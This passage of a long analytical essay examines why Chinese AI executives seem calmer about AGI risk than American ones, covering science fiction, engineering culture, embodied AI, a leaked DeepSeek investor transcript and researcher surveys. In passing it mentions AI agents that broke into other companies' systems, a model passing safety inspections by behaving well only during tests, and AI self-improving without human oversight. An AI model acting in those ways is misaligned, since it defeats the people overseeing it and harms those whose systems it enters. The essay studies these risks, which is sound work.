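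Hostile machines are also easy to find in Chinese science fiction. Shine's *Science fiction writers imagine an AI future* describes *Artificial Gods*, a collection of 14 stories by 12 Chinese writers in which AI is sometimes an innocent creature and sometimes a powerful destroyer. Far more people know MOSS, the computer that commands a space station in the 2019 film *The Wandering Earth*. The film, based on a story by Liu, sold about 100 million tickets in China. In it, MOSS calculates that it should abandon everyone on Earth to save a store of human embryos and seeds. In the 2023 sequel, MOSS concludes that the best way to preserve human civilisation is to destroy humanity, a goal gone wrong in the way Bostrom described.

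Kai-Fu Lee, a former head of Google China who founded the Chinese AI company 01.AI in 2023, co-wrote a book of such fiction, *AI 2041*, with the novelist Chen Qiufan in 2021. Chen wrote ten stories set in the near future, and Lee added an essay on the technology behind each. Their subjects include fake videos, lost jobs and autonomous weapons. Lee thought AGI was unlikely by 2041.

### Do readers believe what they read?

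openDemocracy's *Understanding China’s pragmatic AI optimism* makes a broader case for the influence of fiction. When average Americans imagine AI, the essay argues, they see the killer robot of *The Terminator*, and behind it a tradition that goes back to *Frankenstein*. Chinese science fiction has been preoccupied with national strength since 1902, when the reformer Liang Qichao began a novel set in 2062 in which foreign leaders come to admire a prosperous China. The essay traces this theme through to *The Morning Star of Lingao*, an enormous collective novel from the internet, and to the films of Liu's books, which celebrate science and large-scale engineering.

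The contrast is real, but audiences are not limited to science fiction from their own country. *Terminator Genisys* earned about $113 million in China in 2015, compared with about $90 million in the United States. According to Big Think, American technoculture still dominates the popular imagination, both in China and elsewhere. Chen Qiufan told the Beijing seminar that a generation of Chinese science fiction writers had started by imitating Western ones.

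Americans have read Liu as well. *The Three-Body Problem*, China's most famous novel, won the Hugo Award for best novel in 2015, the first by an Asian author to do so, as Kaiser Kuo notes on his podcast about China. Barack Obama admires it. Mark Zuckerberg chose it for his public book club in 2015, along with *The Player of Games*, which is Amodei's favourite novel, and David Deutsch's *The Beginning of Infinity*, which shaped Yang Zhilin's thinking. A few months later Zuckerberg was still calling Musk's fears hysterical.

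Of two other unworried executives, Jensen Huang fits the strong claim and Yann LeCun does not. Huang told his biographer, Stephen Witt, that he had never read a science fiction book. According to WNYC Studios' *Why the Tech Giant Nvidia May Own the Future*, Witt says that Huang hates the genre. According to the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *The Man Behind the World's Most Coveted Microchip* (2025), Witt also found that Huang sees "zero risk in developing superintelligence". LeCun, however, has often said that *2001: A Space Odyssey*, which he saw as a boy, inspired his interest in AI. The film's computer, HAL, murders most of a spaceship's crew, yet LeCun is no more worried than Huang.

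Dates are also a problem for the strong claim on the Chinese side. Schneider was talking about childhood reading. Hassabis was 12 when *The Player of Games* came out, but Liang was about 21 when *The Three-Body Problem* began to appear, and Tang Jie was finishing his doctorate. Of the three founders, only Yang was young enough to have grown up with it.

Fiction may have mattered more indirectly. Yudkowsky has said that he decided what to do with his life at 16, after reading an author's note in a volume of Vernor Vinge's stories. In the note, Vinge explained why nobody could convincingly write about a mind greater than a human one. Science fiction thus brought Yudkowsky to the subject, and he then persuaded others by argument. In 2007 he published an essay warning readers not to treat films such as *The Terminator* as evidence about real AI. Liu's novels contain an argument at least as alarming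 as Vinge's, but nobody in China is known to have built an institute, a forum and a funding network around it.

The best direct evidence about reading comes from Britain. For *What AI researchers read*, Sarah Dillon, a literary scholar at Cambridge, and Jennifer Schaffer-Goddard interviewed twenty AI researchers working in the United Kingdom about what they read for pleasure. They combined the interviews with existing evidence and proposed that literature plays a part in six areas: research focus, career choice, community formation, public communication, ethical thinking, and models of how society might change.

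The examples are mostly modest. *Tell me what you read (or watch) and I will tell* (Dillon, 2022) describes a researcher who wanted to become an expert in cognitive robotics largely because of Asimov's robot stories. Another recalls that William Gibson's novel *Neuromancer* made his team want a cooler interface but did not give them their research ideas. One of the main British AI centres has communal areas named after Asimov and Banks, and a researcher there took this as a sign that she ought to read them. Several people used Banks's Culture to think about possible futures. They also often had to explain to the public why *The Terminator* was nothing like their work.

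Dillon concludes that stories very rarely influence science directly, by giving a scientist an idea that he then builds, and that many famous examples are legends. Her findings support the weak claim. She also finds that shared books help a group recognise its members and may shut out people who have not read them. The study was a pilot, however, and its six areas are meant as a starting point for further research. Twenty British researchers cannot represent American chief executives, and nobody has published a matching study of Chinese researchers. People are also poor judges of what influenced them, especially in childhood.

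The openDemocracy essay itself offers a cause for Chinese optimism that does not depend on novels. It describes meetings with successful middle-aged technology entrepreneurs in China who remembered hunger, eating meat once a year and earning $10 a month with a university degree. They feared most that AI might return the country to poverty and chaos, which they thought could happen if China adopted it either too slowly or too fast.

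## Does an engineering-first culture explain the difference?

Entrepreneurs who went from eating meat once a year to running technology companies have good reason to trust engineering. Many observers extend the point to the whole country. They say China has an engineering-first culture, and that its AI executives are calm because they think like engineers. The phrase can mean at least four things:

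1. The founders trained as engineers.
2. They judge a technology by what people can do with it.
3. They assume that someone can always fix a faulty machine or switch it off.
4. They work under a state that treats AI as one industrial tool among many.

Only the assumption about faulty machines is a belief about danger. An executive could have an engineering degree, care mostly about useful products, follow the government's industrial plans and still privately expect AI to escape control.

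The executives' training is the easiest part of this explanation to check, and it does not separate the two countries. Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek studied electronic engineering and Tang Jie of Z.ai is a professor of computer science, while Dario Amodei trained in physics and biophysics and Demis Hassabis in computer science and neuroscience. Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, who thinks it absurd to race ahead regardless, and Yang Zhilin of Moonshot, who says fear must not halt progress, took their doctorates at Carnegie Mellon within a few years of each other. Engineers may be calmer than scientists about the risks. Jensen Huang, an electrical engineer, would fit that pattern, but Elon Musk fits it much less well, because he worries about AI and has spent most of his career building rockets and cars.

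### The Industrial Party and its novel

If executives' degrees don't explain the difference, their habits of thought might. The Industrial Party has written more about such habits than any other group in China. According to *Industrial Party*, a glossary entry from the Center for Strategic Translation, which Tanner Greer directs, its commentators are typically young men with a background in science or engineering. They first gathered on message boards in the mid-2000s to argue about weapons, industrial policy and the machines in science fiction. Some are communists and others are democrats, but they agree that the choice of political system is a technical question rather than a moral one, and that technological progress is the only objective measure of social progress. They also dread falling behind, because they blame technological weakness for China's humiliation by foreign powers.

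One of their first quarrels was about how to catch up. Palladium's *China's Exit to Year Zero* (2021) describes how Zhong Qing, an electrical engineer working in Japan, attacked another commentator, Chen Jing. Zhong wanted the state to control key industries and shield them from competition, and he predicted economic collapse if China kept its existing policies. His 2005 book, *Scrub Dishes or Study?*, compares China to a student abroad who can earn a little now by washing dishes or study for a better job later.

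The nationalist writer Wang Xiaodong gave the "Industrial Party" movement its name in 2011. His essay, which appears in English in the Center for Strategic Translation's *A Study of the “Industrial Party” and the “Sentimental Party”*, contrasts people who deal with the measurable, physical world with "sentimentalists" who waste their time on rhetoric and art. "Let the Americans sing and dance while we smelt our iron," he wrote. He thought China's huge number of engineers would decide its future under any political system. The Communist Party has since adopted several policies the movement favours, including self-sufficient supply chains and a preference for heavy industry over consumer software.

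In July of the same year, two high-speed trains collided near the city of Wenzhou, killing forty people. Many journalists blamed the rush to build. Ma Qianzu, a structural engineer, became one of the movement's best-known voices, although he rejects the label. He replied to the journalists that cars kill far more people than trains. He told Afra Wang in *First, Dig the Latrines* that the press had covered the visible catastrophe while "the statistical dead had no representatives".

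In that sentence, Ma counts deaths as an effective altruist might. Someone who counts this way and sees a 1% chance that AI will kill all eight billion people should reckon with 80 million expected deaths, as many as cars would kill in 400 years at 200,000 road deaths a year. Counting deaths is therefore no reason for calm by itself. But an engineer who estimates risks from accident records has no such records for superintelligence, and may leave it out of the calculation altogether.

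Ma also helped to write the movement's favourite novel, *The Morning Star of Lingao* (临高启明), in which about 500 modern Chinese people travel back to Ming-dynasty Hainan island and start an industrial revolution. The book began around 2006 on an internet forum, where someone asked how many people it would take to build a new society from nothing in the past. Participants each wrote a section, and nearly all the active ones have characters based on them. Ma's first contribution was to recommend digging latrines, because several hundred settlers without sanitation would soon face an epidemic. A writer called Xiao Feng later turned the story into a commercial serial.

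The time travellers rule as a closed elite and openly say that the natives have no rights. Ma defends this as progress, arguing that people who understand advanced technology should hold power. He says the writers resented how little say engineers and private businesses had in governing China.

The novel has a small but influential readership. In *Afra Wang on "The Morning Star of Lingao"* (Kuo 2026), Wang describes its fans as an elite of technologists, mostly men, who see themselves as pillars of China's industrialisation. She heard about it from Chinese cryptocurrency enthusiasts who admired how it was produced, though she calls the prose "really bad". No head of a leading AI company is known to have read it, so at best it shows what some of the engineers they hire have in common.

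The novel's heroes also bring records of machines that other people have already built, so they know what each one will do. An AI company, by contrast, trains a model first and then finds out what it can do. Readers of the novel learn a lot about sanitation and organisation but little about machines that surprise their makers.

Afra Wang thinks the Industrial Party's outlook is fading because the economy that supported it has changed. The movement peaked while China was building fastest. Since then, many of its members, including Ma, have learned from excess factory capacity, slow growth and a property crash that engineering cannot solve every problem. She told Kuo that many young people now prefer to "lie flat", doing as little work as they can. If the Industrial Party's outlook were the source of Chinese executives' calm, that calm should be weakening too.

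Ma himself is alarmed. He thinks a rupture may be only 24 months away, or perhaps five years. In his view, existing AI is good enough to displace 99% of people from their work, so it hardly matters whether anyone achieves AGI. He compares the displaced workers to the weavers of Bengal, who lost their livelihoods to cheap British cloth, and says that many people die when an economy has no use for them.

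Afra Wang compares Ma's position to that of some American "doomers", who also expect upheaval too soon for long-term planning. But Ma fears AI that works exactly as its owners intend, and he doesn't mention people losing control of it. He expects a catastrophe despite his engineering outlook, though that outlook may have shaped the kind he expects. Political caution is a less likely reason for him not to mention loss of control, because he criticises the government's economic record in the same interview.

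### An engineering state?

Dan Wang's *Empire of Engineers* (2025), an excerpt from his book *Breakneck*, is about the people who govern rather than company founders. He calls China an engineering state and the United States a lawyerly society. By 2002 all nine members of the Politburo Standing Committee, the Communist Party's highest body, had trained as engineers. Hu Jintao, who became general secretary that year, had spent a decade building dams. Dan Wang says America's elite is mostly lawyers and is better at blocking projects than building them.

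He admires China's railways and bridges but not its leaders' attempts to engineer people. The leaders sometimes seem to him like hydraulic engineers who think they can direct all human activity by turning valves. He blames this attitude for the one-child policy and for the zero-Covid lockdowns, which confined millions of people to their homes.

Dan Wang applies the contrast to AI in his annual essay, *2025 letter*. He writes that Chinese founders talk about AI "mostly as a technology to be harnessed" and that their companies have been more interested in putting it into robots and production lines than in building superintelligence. To him, San Francisco seems preoccupied with "decisive strategic advantage", Bostrom's term for a technological lead big enough to dominate the world. People who expect such a lead within a few years lose interest in slower problems. However, his observation about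 Chinese founders is about how they talk, and he does not name any of them.

The engineering state might explain the assumption that someone can always switch off a faulty machine. Officials who could close a city of 25 million people may feel sure they could also shut down a rogue AI. Zero-Covid is a poor precedent for that confidence. The policy collapsed in late 2022 because the virus was spreading faster than officials could trace it, and software can copy itself even faster. Sisson (2026), reviewing *Breakneck*, thinks its real lesson is how little control any government has over a large, connected society, whether engineers or lawyers run it.

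Critics have attacked the contrast itself. In *Engineers, Lawyers, and the Costs of ‘Building’*, Aoqi Wu cites a count by the researcher Jonathon Sine showing that engineers made up 70% of the Politburo, the wider leadership body, in 2002, 20% in 2017 and 33% in 2022. China published its national plan to lead the world in AI in 2017, the year with the lowest share of the three. Wu adds that Xi Jinping studied chemistry during the Cultural Revolution, when academic standards had collapsed, and did not rise through a career in engineering.

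Wu's more general objection is that the book mistakes a stage of development for national character. Americans pushed railways across the continent in the 1860s with land grants, political bargains and brute force, and only later created the legal protections that slow building today. Grenville, an economist at the Lowy Institute in Australia, points out that lawyerly America once built the Tennessee Valley Authority's dams and the interstate highways. Franklin Roosevelt, who created the Authority, was a lawyer. Project Syndicate's *Lawless State Capitalism Is No Answer to China’s Rise* (2025) notes that commentators drew much the same contrast between America and Japan forty years ago, shortly before Japan's economy stalled.

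Dan Wang anticipates some of this, conceding that daily life in China is messy and that people find ways around the engineers' demands. But even if he is right about infrastructure, his contrast fits AI badly. If lawyers made Americans cautious, we would expect the loudest warnings about AI to have come from them, but those warnings came from scientists and engineers who were building it.

### AI plus everything else

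China's main AI policy of recent years, "AI+", supports the claim about the state more directly. The name is short for pairings such as AI plus manufacturing or AI plus scientific research. In August 2025 China's cabinet set adoption targets for AI agents and AI-equipped devices in the main parts of the economy, of 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. Dan Wang advises taking such numbers seriously but not literally. Chatham House describes AI+ as a focus of the Five-Year Plan that China launched in March 2026.

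Matt Sheehan told Thompson that Xi Jinping sees AI as a way to improve a huge number of industries. When a model solves a famous mathematics problem, an official with that outlook may ask which laboratories and factories could use it. He may see a safety incident as a fault to repair. Americans interpret the same events as part of a story about AGI.

Thompson calls the Chinese view polytheistic, because it treats AI as one of several important bets alongside cars and energy, and the American view monotheistic. This slightly overstates the contrast, since Sheehan also says that AI is now "far and away" the technology Chinese leaders care about most. The two countries therefore differ more about AI's purpose than its importance.

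Some prominent Chinese figures defend the practical view. Zilan Qian reports in ChinaTalk that Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI strategy, thinks bringing AI to everyone matters more than chasing the grand narrative of AGI. Ren Zhengfei of Huawei says China uses AI to solve practical development problems, while Americans pursue AGI to answer philosophical questions about human and superhuman existence. Brian Tse of Concordia AI similarly says in The Cognitive Revolution's *Chinese AI* that his colleagues in China are less concerned with dates for AGI or an intelligence explosion than with building useful applications.

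This is a difference in attention, and people can differ in attention without disagreeing. An executive who spends his days selling software to factories may have no opinion about whether a superintelligence would obey him. He might tell a survey the risk is low because he has never thought about it, then change his answer after an hour's conversation. Pachocki and Yann LeCun, by contrast, have thought about it for years and reached opposite conclusions.

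Policy language can also hide ambitions that look more American. Qian finds that state-backed laboratories interpret AI+ creatively to justify AGI research. In September 2025 one of them, the Shanghai Innovation Institute, described a system that feeds records of its own work back into training. The institute said the system had discovered more than 100 new neural network designs in two days. MiniMax, a Chinese company that its peers see as purely commercial, said in February 2026 that AI was generating 80% of its newly committed code. Neither used the Chinese term for recursive self-improvement, but Qian doesn't think they were hiding anything, because automating code is useful whatever one believes about AGI.

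Martin Chorzempa goes further. He thinks Chinese companies care more about AGI and self-improvement than most people believe, and calls himself an outlier for this view. He told Thompson that on calls with investors, some of them discuss trying to unleash self-improvement. On this evidence, a habit of judging technology by its uses doesn't stop a company from trying to build the kind of system that worries Americans, though it may stop people there from describing it that way.

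### The slow road through robots

In Qian's account, many Chinese scientists do think about AGI but expect it to come by a different route. Zhang Peng, the chief executive of Z.ai, described this route in an interview before his company's stock market listing. Engineers first build a "brain" that handles language, images and the physical world, then give it hands and feet. The system acts, observes the result, learns from it and changes its own model.

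Part of this brain is a world model, which predicts how the robot's surroundings will change when it acts, much as a language model predicts the next word. The robot supplies experience that text and simulations lack. Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner who teaches in Beijing, calls embodied AI (AI that acts through a body) crucial for understanding the physical world. Zhou Bowen, director of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, puts physical interaction at the last stage before AGI. Eddie Wu of Alibaba argues that AI cannot keep improving itself on a fixed stock of data, because such data contains only what people have already expressed.

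These ideas have reached the top of the government. In April 2025 Zheng Nanning, a professor from Xi'an, briefed the Politburo on AI at a session Xi chaired. Zheng regards AGI as a machine that can perceive, act in and adapt to the physical and social world.

American executives mostly describe a self-improvement loop made of software. Amodei said in January 2026 that AI might do most or all of a software engineer's work within six to twelve months, and Sam Altman's target for AI that builds its own successor is 2028. The type of loop greatly affects how fast AI improves. Suppose, for illustration, that each round makes a system 10% more capable, so that it is about ten times as capable after 24 rounds (1.1^24 ≈ 9.8). That takes less than six months if each round needs a week of computing, but twelve years if each round takes half a year because people have to build robots and collect data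 from them.

A slower loop leaves more time to notice a dangerous flaw. Suppose inspectors have an even chance of finding one in any half-year. In the fast case, the flaw has roughly a 50% chance of going unnoticed until the system is ten times as capable. In the slow case, it has about a 1 in 17 million chance of going unnoticed for the 24 half-years this would take. Someone who expects the slow loop would therefore be calmer in private as well as in public, so here the engineering explanation does point to a difference in belief.

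Passing 24 inspections is reassuring only if each one is an independent chance to find the flaw. A system that had learned to behave well during tests could pass all 24 for that reason. Robots also give a system more ways to act. By the time anyone became worried, a country might depend on millions of robots and be unable to switch them off without closing its factories.

Not everyone who favours the slower route to AGI finds it reassuring. Yao and another scientist Qian mentions, Zhang Yaqin of Tsinghua University, joined Hinton and Bengio in warning in a 2024 *Science* article that unchecked AI could end in human extinction. However, some Americans who believe that intelligence needs contact with the physical world are also calm about the risks, including LeCun and the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who has argued since the 1980s that intelligence needs a body. This technical belief may influence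 people's views of the risks more than their country does, although Yao's example shows that it doesn't determine them.

It is also less common in the Chinese companies than the contrast suggests. DeepSeek has shown no clear interest in robots, and Z.ai treats coding agents as central despite Zhang Peng's description of the loop. Qian finds no single Chinese path to AGI, and her evidence for the slow road is strongest for professors and state laboratory directors, who do not run the companies.

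### Culture, or chips and factories?

Qian does not think culture alone explains why Chinese scientists prefer robots. Chinese companies are short of computing power, and a software explosion would benefit whoever has the most chips. The companies therefore have an incentive to favour a theory of AGI in which chips matter less and factories matter more. She sees the same self-interest in America, which has plenty of chips and weaker manufacturing. She thinks sincere conviction, the chip shortage and the government's emphasis on practical uses have probably reinforced one another.

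Chinese AI companies do face a shortage of advanced chips. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, written after a major AI conference in Shanghai, reports that practitioners put Huawei's AI chips about two generations behind the leading ones. Chinese companies still train their most advanced models largely on foreign chips, which they access through partners abroad.

The chip shortage cannot have created China's interest in embodied AI, although it may have brought the field more money and supporters. The United States first restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, but Zhang Bo of Tsinghua University had begun pioneering embodied AI in China in the 1980s, and Zhu Song-chun had set up an institute in Beijing in 2020 to pursue AGI along similar lines. Factories are a better candidate for an early cause, since China was already the world's largest manufacturer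 by 2010.

In Wuhan, developers have combined the idea with AI+. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, they hope that AI that learns from all human activity in the real world will lead to AGI and then keep improving through use. They see spreading AI through industry as a way to build AGI, so a Chinese executive who talks only about factories may be describing the same ambition as an American who talks about superintelligence.

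To test whether an engineering culture explains why Chinese executives treat AI as a tool, we need separate evidence of that culture. If the only evidence is that they treat AI as a tool, the explanation is circular.

Researchers who moved from China to the United States could help test whether an engineering culture explains the difference. Dan Wang notes that a large share of the researchers at American AI companies took degrees at Chinese universities. If growing up in an engineering culture makes people less worried about AGI, these researchers should worry less than American-born colleagues who do the same work. If the people around them matter more, the two groups should hold similar views after a few years. Nobody has published such a comparison, and it would have to account for how people who emigrate may differ from those who stay.

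China's record with other dangerous technologies is a second test of this explanation. After the Fukushima nuclear disaster in Japan in March 2011, the Chinese government stopped approving new nuclear power stations for more than a year. After the Wenzhou train crash that July, it cut the speed of its fastest trains and suspended approvals for new railways. Officials with an engineering outlook were willing to slow down, but they did so in response to deadly accidents rather than warnings about possible ones.

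If AI executives share that habit, a serious accident in China would alarm them more than another translation of Bostrom's work would. The AI agents that broke into other companies' systems in 2026 came from American companies, so an engineer in Beijing could easily see those incidents as faults in a competitor's product.

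## What do Chinese AI leaders and researchers say in private or anonymously?

Unlike the professors and laboratory directors who expect AGI to come through robots, Liang Wenfeng runs one of China's leading AI companies, DeepSeek. In May 2026 he spent almost four hours on a Zoom call explaining his plans to investors in the company's first funding round. Liang seldom speaks in public and meant this talk to be private, but in July a 42-page transcript spread through Chinese chat groups.

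### How reliable is the transcript?

According to a note in the file, the recording was made on 20 May, speech-recognition software transcribed it, and an AI system tidied the text without separating the speakers, though another version labels them. Huxiu published the text and warned readers that names, numbers and wording might be wrong. DeepSeek did not officially confirm it, according to *Low profile, high AI ambition* (Feng, 2026).

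Institutions with a stake in DeepSeek told 李 and 温 that the meeting had taken place in May and that the contents of the transcript were genuine. *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts* (Fan and Li, 2026) reports that DeepSeek suspended a second funding round days after the posts went viral, partly because the online reports of Liang's remarks had frustrated him. This is an indirect sign that the transcript is genuine, but a fake might have annoyed him too, and Bloomberg, which published the article, had not verified the transcript.

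姚 (2026), in *这份42页的PDF，确实很“梁文锋*, is more suspicious of the transcript. No audio has surfaced, and the text sounds just as people expect Liang to sound, which makes it easy to believe but would also make it easy to forge. A forger could have drawn on TMTPOST's *DeepSeek Founder Prioritizes AGI Rather Than Profits* (2026), which reported two days after the meeting that Liang was telling investors AGI research came before commercial products. AI editing may also have made his reasoning neater than it was. Still, his plan for AGI is very unlikely to come from a transcription error, because it recurs in his opening talk and his answers to investors. Single figures and phrases are less reliable.

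### Liang's staircase

Liang compared progress in AI to a staircase on which each step rests on the one below. Starting from language models, he described five steps:

1. Chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model works through a problem in writing before it answers, was the step of 2025.
2. Agents were the step of 2026.
3. Continual learning, the ability to go on learning from experience as people do, comes next. Nobody has yet found a method that works well.
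4. A model that learns in this way will be able to do everything people can do. That includes AI research, so it will develop its own successor.
5. Robots come last, and will do housework and look after the elderly.

Liang thinks existing models already outperform people when given a clear task and all the background, but in ordinary work nobody can supply all the background. A new employee takes perhaps two months to learn how a company works, and after that a manager can say "ask Xiao Wang to come over" without further explanation. A model needs someone to tell it who Xiao Wang is, what he does and where to find him. Once a model can spend two months learning the job as an employee does, Liang said, it can take the employee's place.

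Liang used the word singularity (奇点) for the fourth step and then partly took it back. He said the prophets of long ago had imagined a single moment, but he expected a gradual process that might last quite a long time. An investor asked whether that meant there would be no critical point. Liang agreed, but added that progress would not be linear, because AI can speed up research on AI.

Those two claims are consistent. If a system's ability doubles every year, it rises 32-fold in five years, so growth is not linear, but there is no critical point because every year brings the same doubling. If instead the first doubling takes 12 months and each later one takes half as long as the one before, the doublings take 12 + 6 + 3 + 1.5 + … months. That total never exceeds 24, so ability would grow without limit within two years. This is a singularity in the mathematical sense, and Liang does not expect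 it. His view is less reassuring than it sounds, however, because it does not specify the doubling time, and ability that doubled every month would have no critical point either.

Liang's order reverses the one many Chinese scientists prefer. He wants to leave robots until after the fourth step, because building them first would be exhausting and a self-improving model could do most of the work. He also said that world models did not matter much to the limits of intelligence at this stage. His plan is therefore for software to improve itself repeatedly, much as Amodei and Altman describe, so his calm does not come from a belief that AGI has to wait for robots.

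He comes close to defining AGI as self-improvement. Until robots exist, he said, he wants AGI to help make the next version of the model. Many people at DeepSeek think their models should be useful to DeepSeek first and to customers second, because they believe that is the fastest way to reach AGI.

Liang also expects AI to go beyond human knowledge. When an investor asked whether training on human data would limit AI to what people had already done, he mentioned AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that played a Go move no human had tried. He thought there might be a limit but could not see one. He was vaguer when asked how long AGI would take, and talked mainly about when Chinese models would match foreign ones.

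### What Liang left out

Liang thus accepts that AGI is possible and that it will build something better than itself. But neither he nor anyone else mentions AI safety, alignment or loss of control in the copy of the transcript hosted by the Chinese financial website Gelonghui. The closest topic they discuss is hallucination, where a model's output is false but sounds confident. Liang called it a product problem that better training could reduce, and not a priority.

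He said the greatest risk was that his team might break up. He was certain they would achieve AGI as long as nobody left, and that other setbacks would only delay it. He described the company as acting out of great goodwill towards the world, so he had moral as well as commercial aims, but he did not suggest that the technology might defeat those aims.

Machine transcription could lose a remark or garble a technical term, but it is unlikely to have removed a whole subject from a talk this long. It is less clear how much to infer from the omission. Much of the meeting was about prices, and a founder would have little reason to bring up loss of control while discussing them. But Liang also described a model that designs its own successor, and he thought of how much work it would save, whereas Tang Jie of Z.ai thinks of human oversight at that point.

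Fear of the authorities does not explain the omission very well. Liang spoke frankly about how few advanced chips DeepSeek had and said he would eagerly spend all its money on Nvidia's, which was awkward to say when China is trying to replace them. The host begged the investors not to share a screen recording or sensitive details such as the number of chips. But a state AI fund took part in the funding round, so Liang could not assume that officials would never hear what he said.

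The investors had come to decide how far to trust him with their money, and they asked about computing power, data, staff and revenue. None asked whether the technology was dangerous, so a founder who feared it was might have seen no reason to raise the subject.

How much a founder's silence reveals depends on how often a worried founder would speak up. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a founder is equally likely to be worried or not, and an unworried founder would bring up loss of control at such a meeting 5% of the time. If a worried founder would do so 30% of the time, silence lowers the chance that he is worried from 50% to about 42% (0.35 / 0.825). If a worried founder would do so 80% of the time, the chance falls to about 17% (0.1 / 0.575). The 30% figure seems more realistic for a meeting about money. Greg Brockman's private notes from 2017 were also about money, yet a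 few months later he wrote to Musk that winning would not matter if everyone died.

### The same man in 2023 and 2024

Until the leak, almost everything known about Liang's views came from two interviews with the Chinese outlet 暗涌. The first appeared in May 2023, just after his hedge fund, High-Flyer, named its new AI company. 于 (2023) reported in *The Madness of High-Flyer* that DeepSeek aimed at real human-level AI and wanted to uncover the mysteries of AGI as well as copy ChatGPT. Liang said he had bought thousands of chips mainly out of curiosity. In a passage that 姚 quotes, Liang admitted that one probably could not find a commercial reason for basic research.

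DeepSeek had still not raised outside capital by the second interview, in July 2024, according to ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*, which translates the interview. Liang said the goal was AGI and guessed that it might take two, five or ten years, but that it would come within people's lifetimes. He wanted Chinese companies to contribute original research and stop relying on other people's inventions. He also denied that his staff were geniuses, as he did again in 2026.

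His ambition therefore predates the investors, so he is much less likely to have invented it to raise money. He did change his mind about details, such as systems that handle images and sound. He named them as one of three main bets in 2024, but in 2026 he called them a component of intelligence and not its main line. 姚 noticed that "restraint" had become his word for giving away models, charging low prices and not chasing users, which he thought made AGI more likely.

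Liang sounded much the same in the closed meeting as he does in public, though he went into more detail. If he had been hiding alarm from journalists, some of it would have been more likely to show there. This is modest evidence that his calm is real, since it comes from one person at one afternoon meeting.

### Two worried researchers at DeepSeek

Some of Liang's employees are less cheerful. Liu Shengyu, whose job is to make DeepSeek's models run fast, published a blog post in September 2026 called "I have no choice but to bury my talent in yesterday". When readers asked what prompt he had used to generate it, he replied that he had written it by hand. Liu had been in a selective computing class at Peking University, had captained the university's supercomputing team and had joined DeepSeek in April 2025. 字母榜's *“我希望革我自己命的人是我自己”，DeepSeek工程师拥抱AI加速恐惧* explains that the better his code, the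 faster the model runs, and the sooner it will write such code better than he does. Liu wrote that if somebody had to make him obsolete, he would rather do it himself.

Liu imagined two futures. The first was communism, in which AI frees people from scarcity and everyone lives much better. He broke off there, saying in Zhang's translation, "let's stop here; I'm worried this won't clear the censors otherwise". The second was *Cyberpunk 2077*, a video game set in a city that corporations dominate. In that future, a tiny minority gets the best AI and comes close to "machine ascension" while everyone else gets feeble versions.

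He cut short the hopeful passage, which was about communism. He evidently thought it riskier to develop that opinion than to write, under his own name, that AI would destroy his career, that companies might use it to rule everyone else or that humanity was bent on ruining itself. Five days later the post was still online, a state-owned news outlet had covered it sympathetically, and DeepSeek had neither defended him nor asked him to take it down. The post passed 100,000 views within two days, largely because it attacked Anthropic. According to the Korean outlet iNews24, he wrote the next day that the attack had not been his purpose and that the views were only his own.

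Censors therefore don't stop every Chinese AI researcher from expressing dread. But Liu dreads what people will do with AI. In the passages that Zhang translates, the AI does what its owners want, and the harm comes from who the owners are and from a race that nobody can leave. Liu's remedy is to give everyone the best models, which is also DeepSeek's business strategy. According to 字母榜, Liu said he could not tell whether idealism or the company's interest drove him and saw no need to separate them.

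His employer, Liang, seems less worried about concentrated power. He told investors that nobody could monopolise AI, because a company that tried to capture 5% of the world's output would lose to a rival content with 1%, which would lose to one content with 0.1%. He said OpenAI had expected to dominate the world but would face one challenger after another. If Liang is right, competition will prevent Liu's second future without anyone having to campaign against it.

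Chen Deli, another DeepSeek researcher, told a conference in November 2025 that people and AI would enjoy a "honeymoon period" for three to five years. In ten years, he said, AI might replace the vast majority of jobs and society would face huge challenges (Tech Buzz China, *CHEN Deli (陈德立)*, 2026). The speech was public but unusually informative. *DeepSeek Is Warning of a Jobpocalypse* (Thorbecke, 2025) notes that he touched on a topic Beijing had spent years trying to bury.

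Chen's research includes alignment, so he must know the argument about loss of control, but he chose to warn the public about jobs. When speaking to investors, Liang described machines taking over an employee's job as a technical milestone and did not discuss what the employee would do afterwards. Chen and Liu, like Ma Qianzu of the Industrial Party, fear that AI will work as intended and leave most people with nothing to sell.

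### Self-improvement as an ordinary goal

Like Liang, other Chinese company leaders want AI to build better AI, and by November 2026 some were saying so openly. Z.ai had its plan for a self-training model, and Tencent's chief AI scientist called recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea", jacquesthibs reports. The idea is plain because AI research consists largely of writing code and running experiments, and models already do both, which is also why many Americans find it alarming.

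These remarks and Liang's meeting support Martin Chorzempa's minority view that Chinese companies take AGI and self-improvement more seriously than outsiders think. Thompson says that several experts long insisted China was not "AGI-pilled" but are becoming less certain. He adds that Chinese researchers are publishing more papers on what they call "L5" AI, which could govern its own self-improvement without human intervention.

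jacquesthibs has the impression that Chinese companies accept AGI but not superintelligence, but allows that attitudes may shift quickly. Liang only partly fits this description. He expects a machine that can do everything people can, then improves itself faster and faster towards a limit he cannot see, which is most of what Bostrom means by the path to superintelligence. But he pictures the result as cheaper software, housework and care for the elderly. He seems to accept that AI will improve itself in this way without expecting the upheaval that Americans think will follow.

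One reason may be that he thinks more about experiments than about ideas. He told investors that DeepSeek lacked chips rather than talent. Suppose researchers spend half their time thinking and programming and half waiting for experiments to finish. An AI that did the thinking and programming instantly would only double the speed of research. If experiments took just a tenth of the time, the same AI would make research ten times as fast. People who are always waiting for chips have good reason to expect self-improvement to be slow, at least until they get more.

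### Surveys of researchers

A leaked meeting and a blog post can show what a few people think, but only surveys can show whether their views are common. The available surveys are of researchers or the general public, and none is of executives specifically.

The best-known regional comparison comes from the first survey of AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues, in 2016. They wrote to 1,634 people who had published at the previous year's two leading machine-learning conferences, and 352 replied. Respondents estimated when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Because the wording of such questions can change the answers, Grace's team asked some for the year by which this would have a given probability of happening, and others for the probability that it would happen by a given year.

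As a group, they saw an even chance within 45 years. Those with first degrees from Asia put it at 30 years, and those with first degrees from North America at 74. The gap was wider still between the two largest national groups, with 28 years for China and 76 for the United States. Seniority and citation counts made no clear difference.

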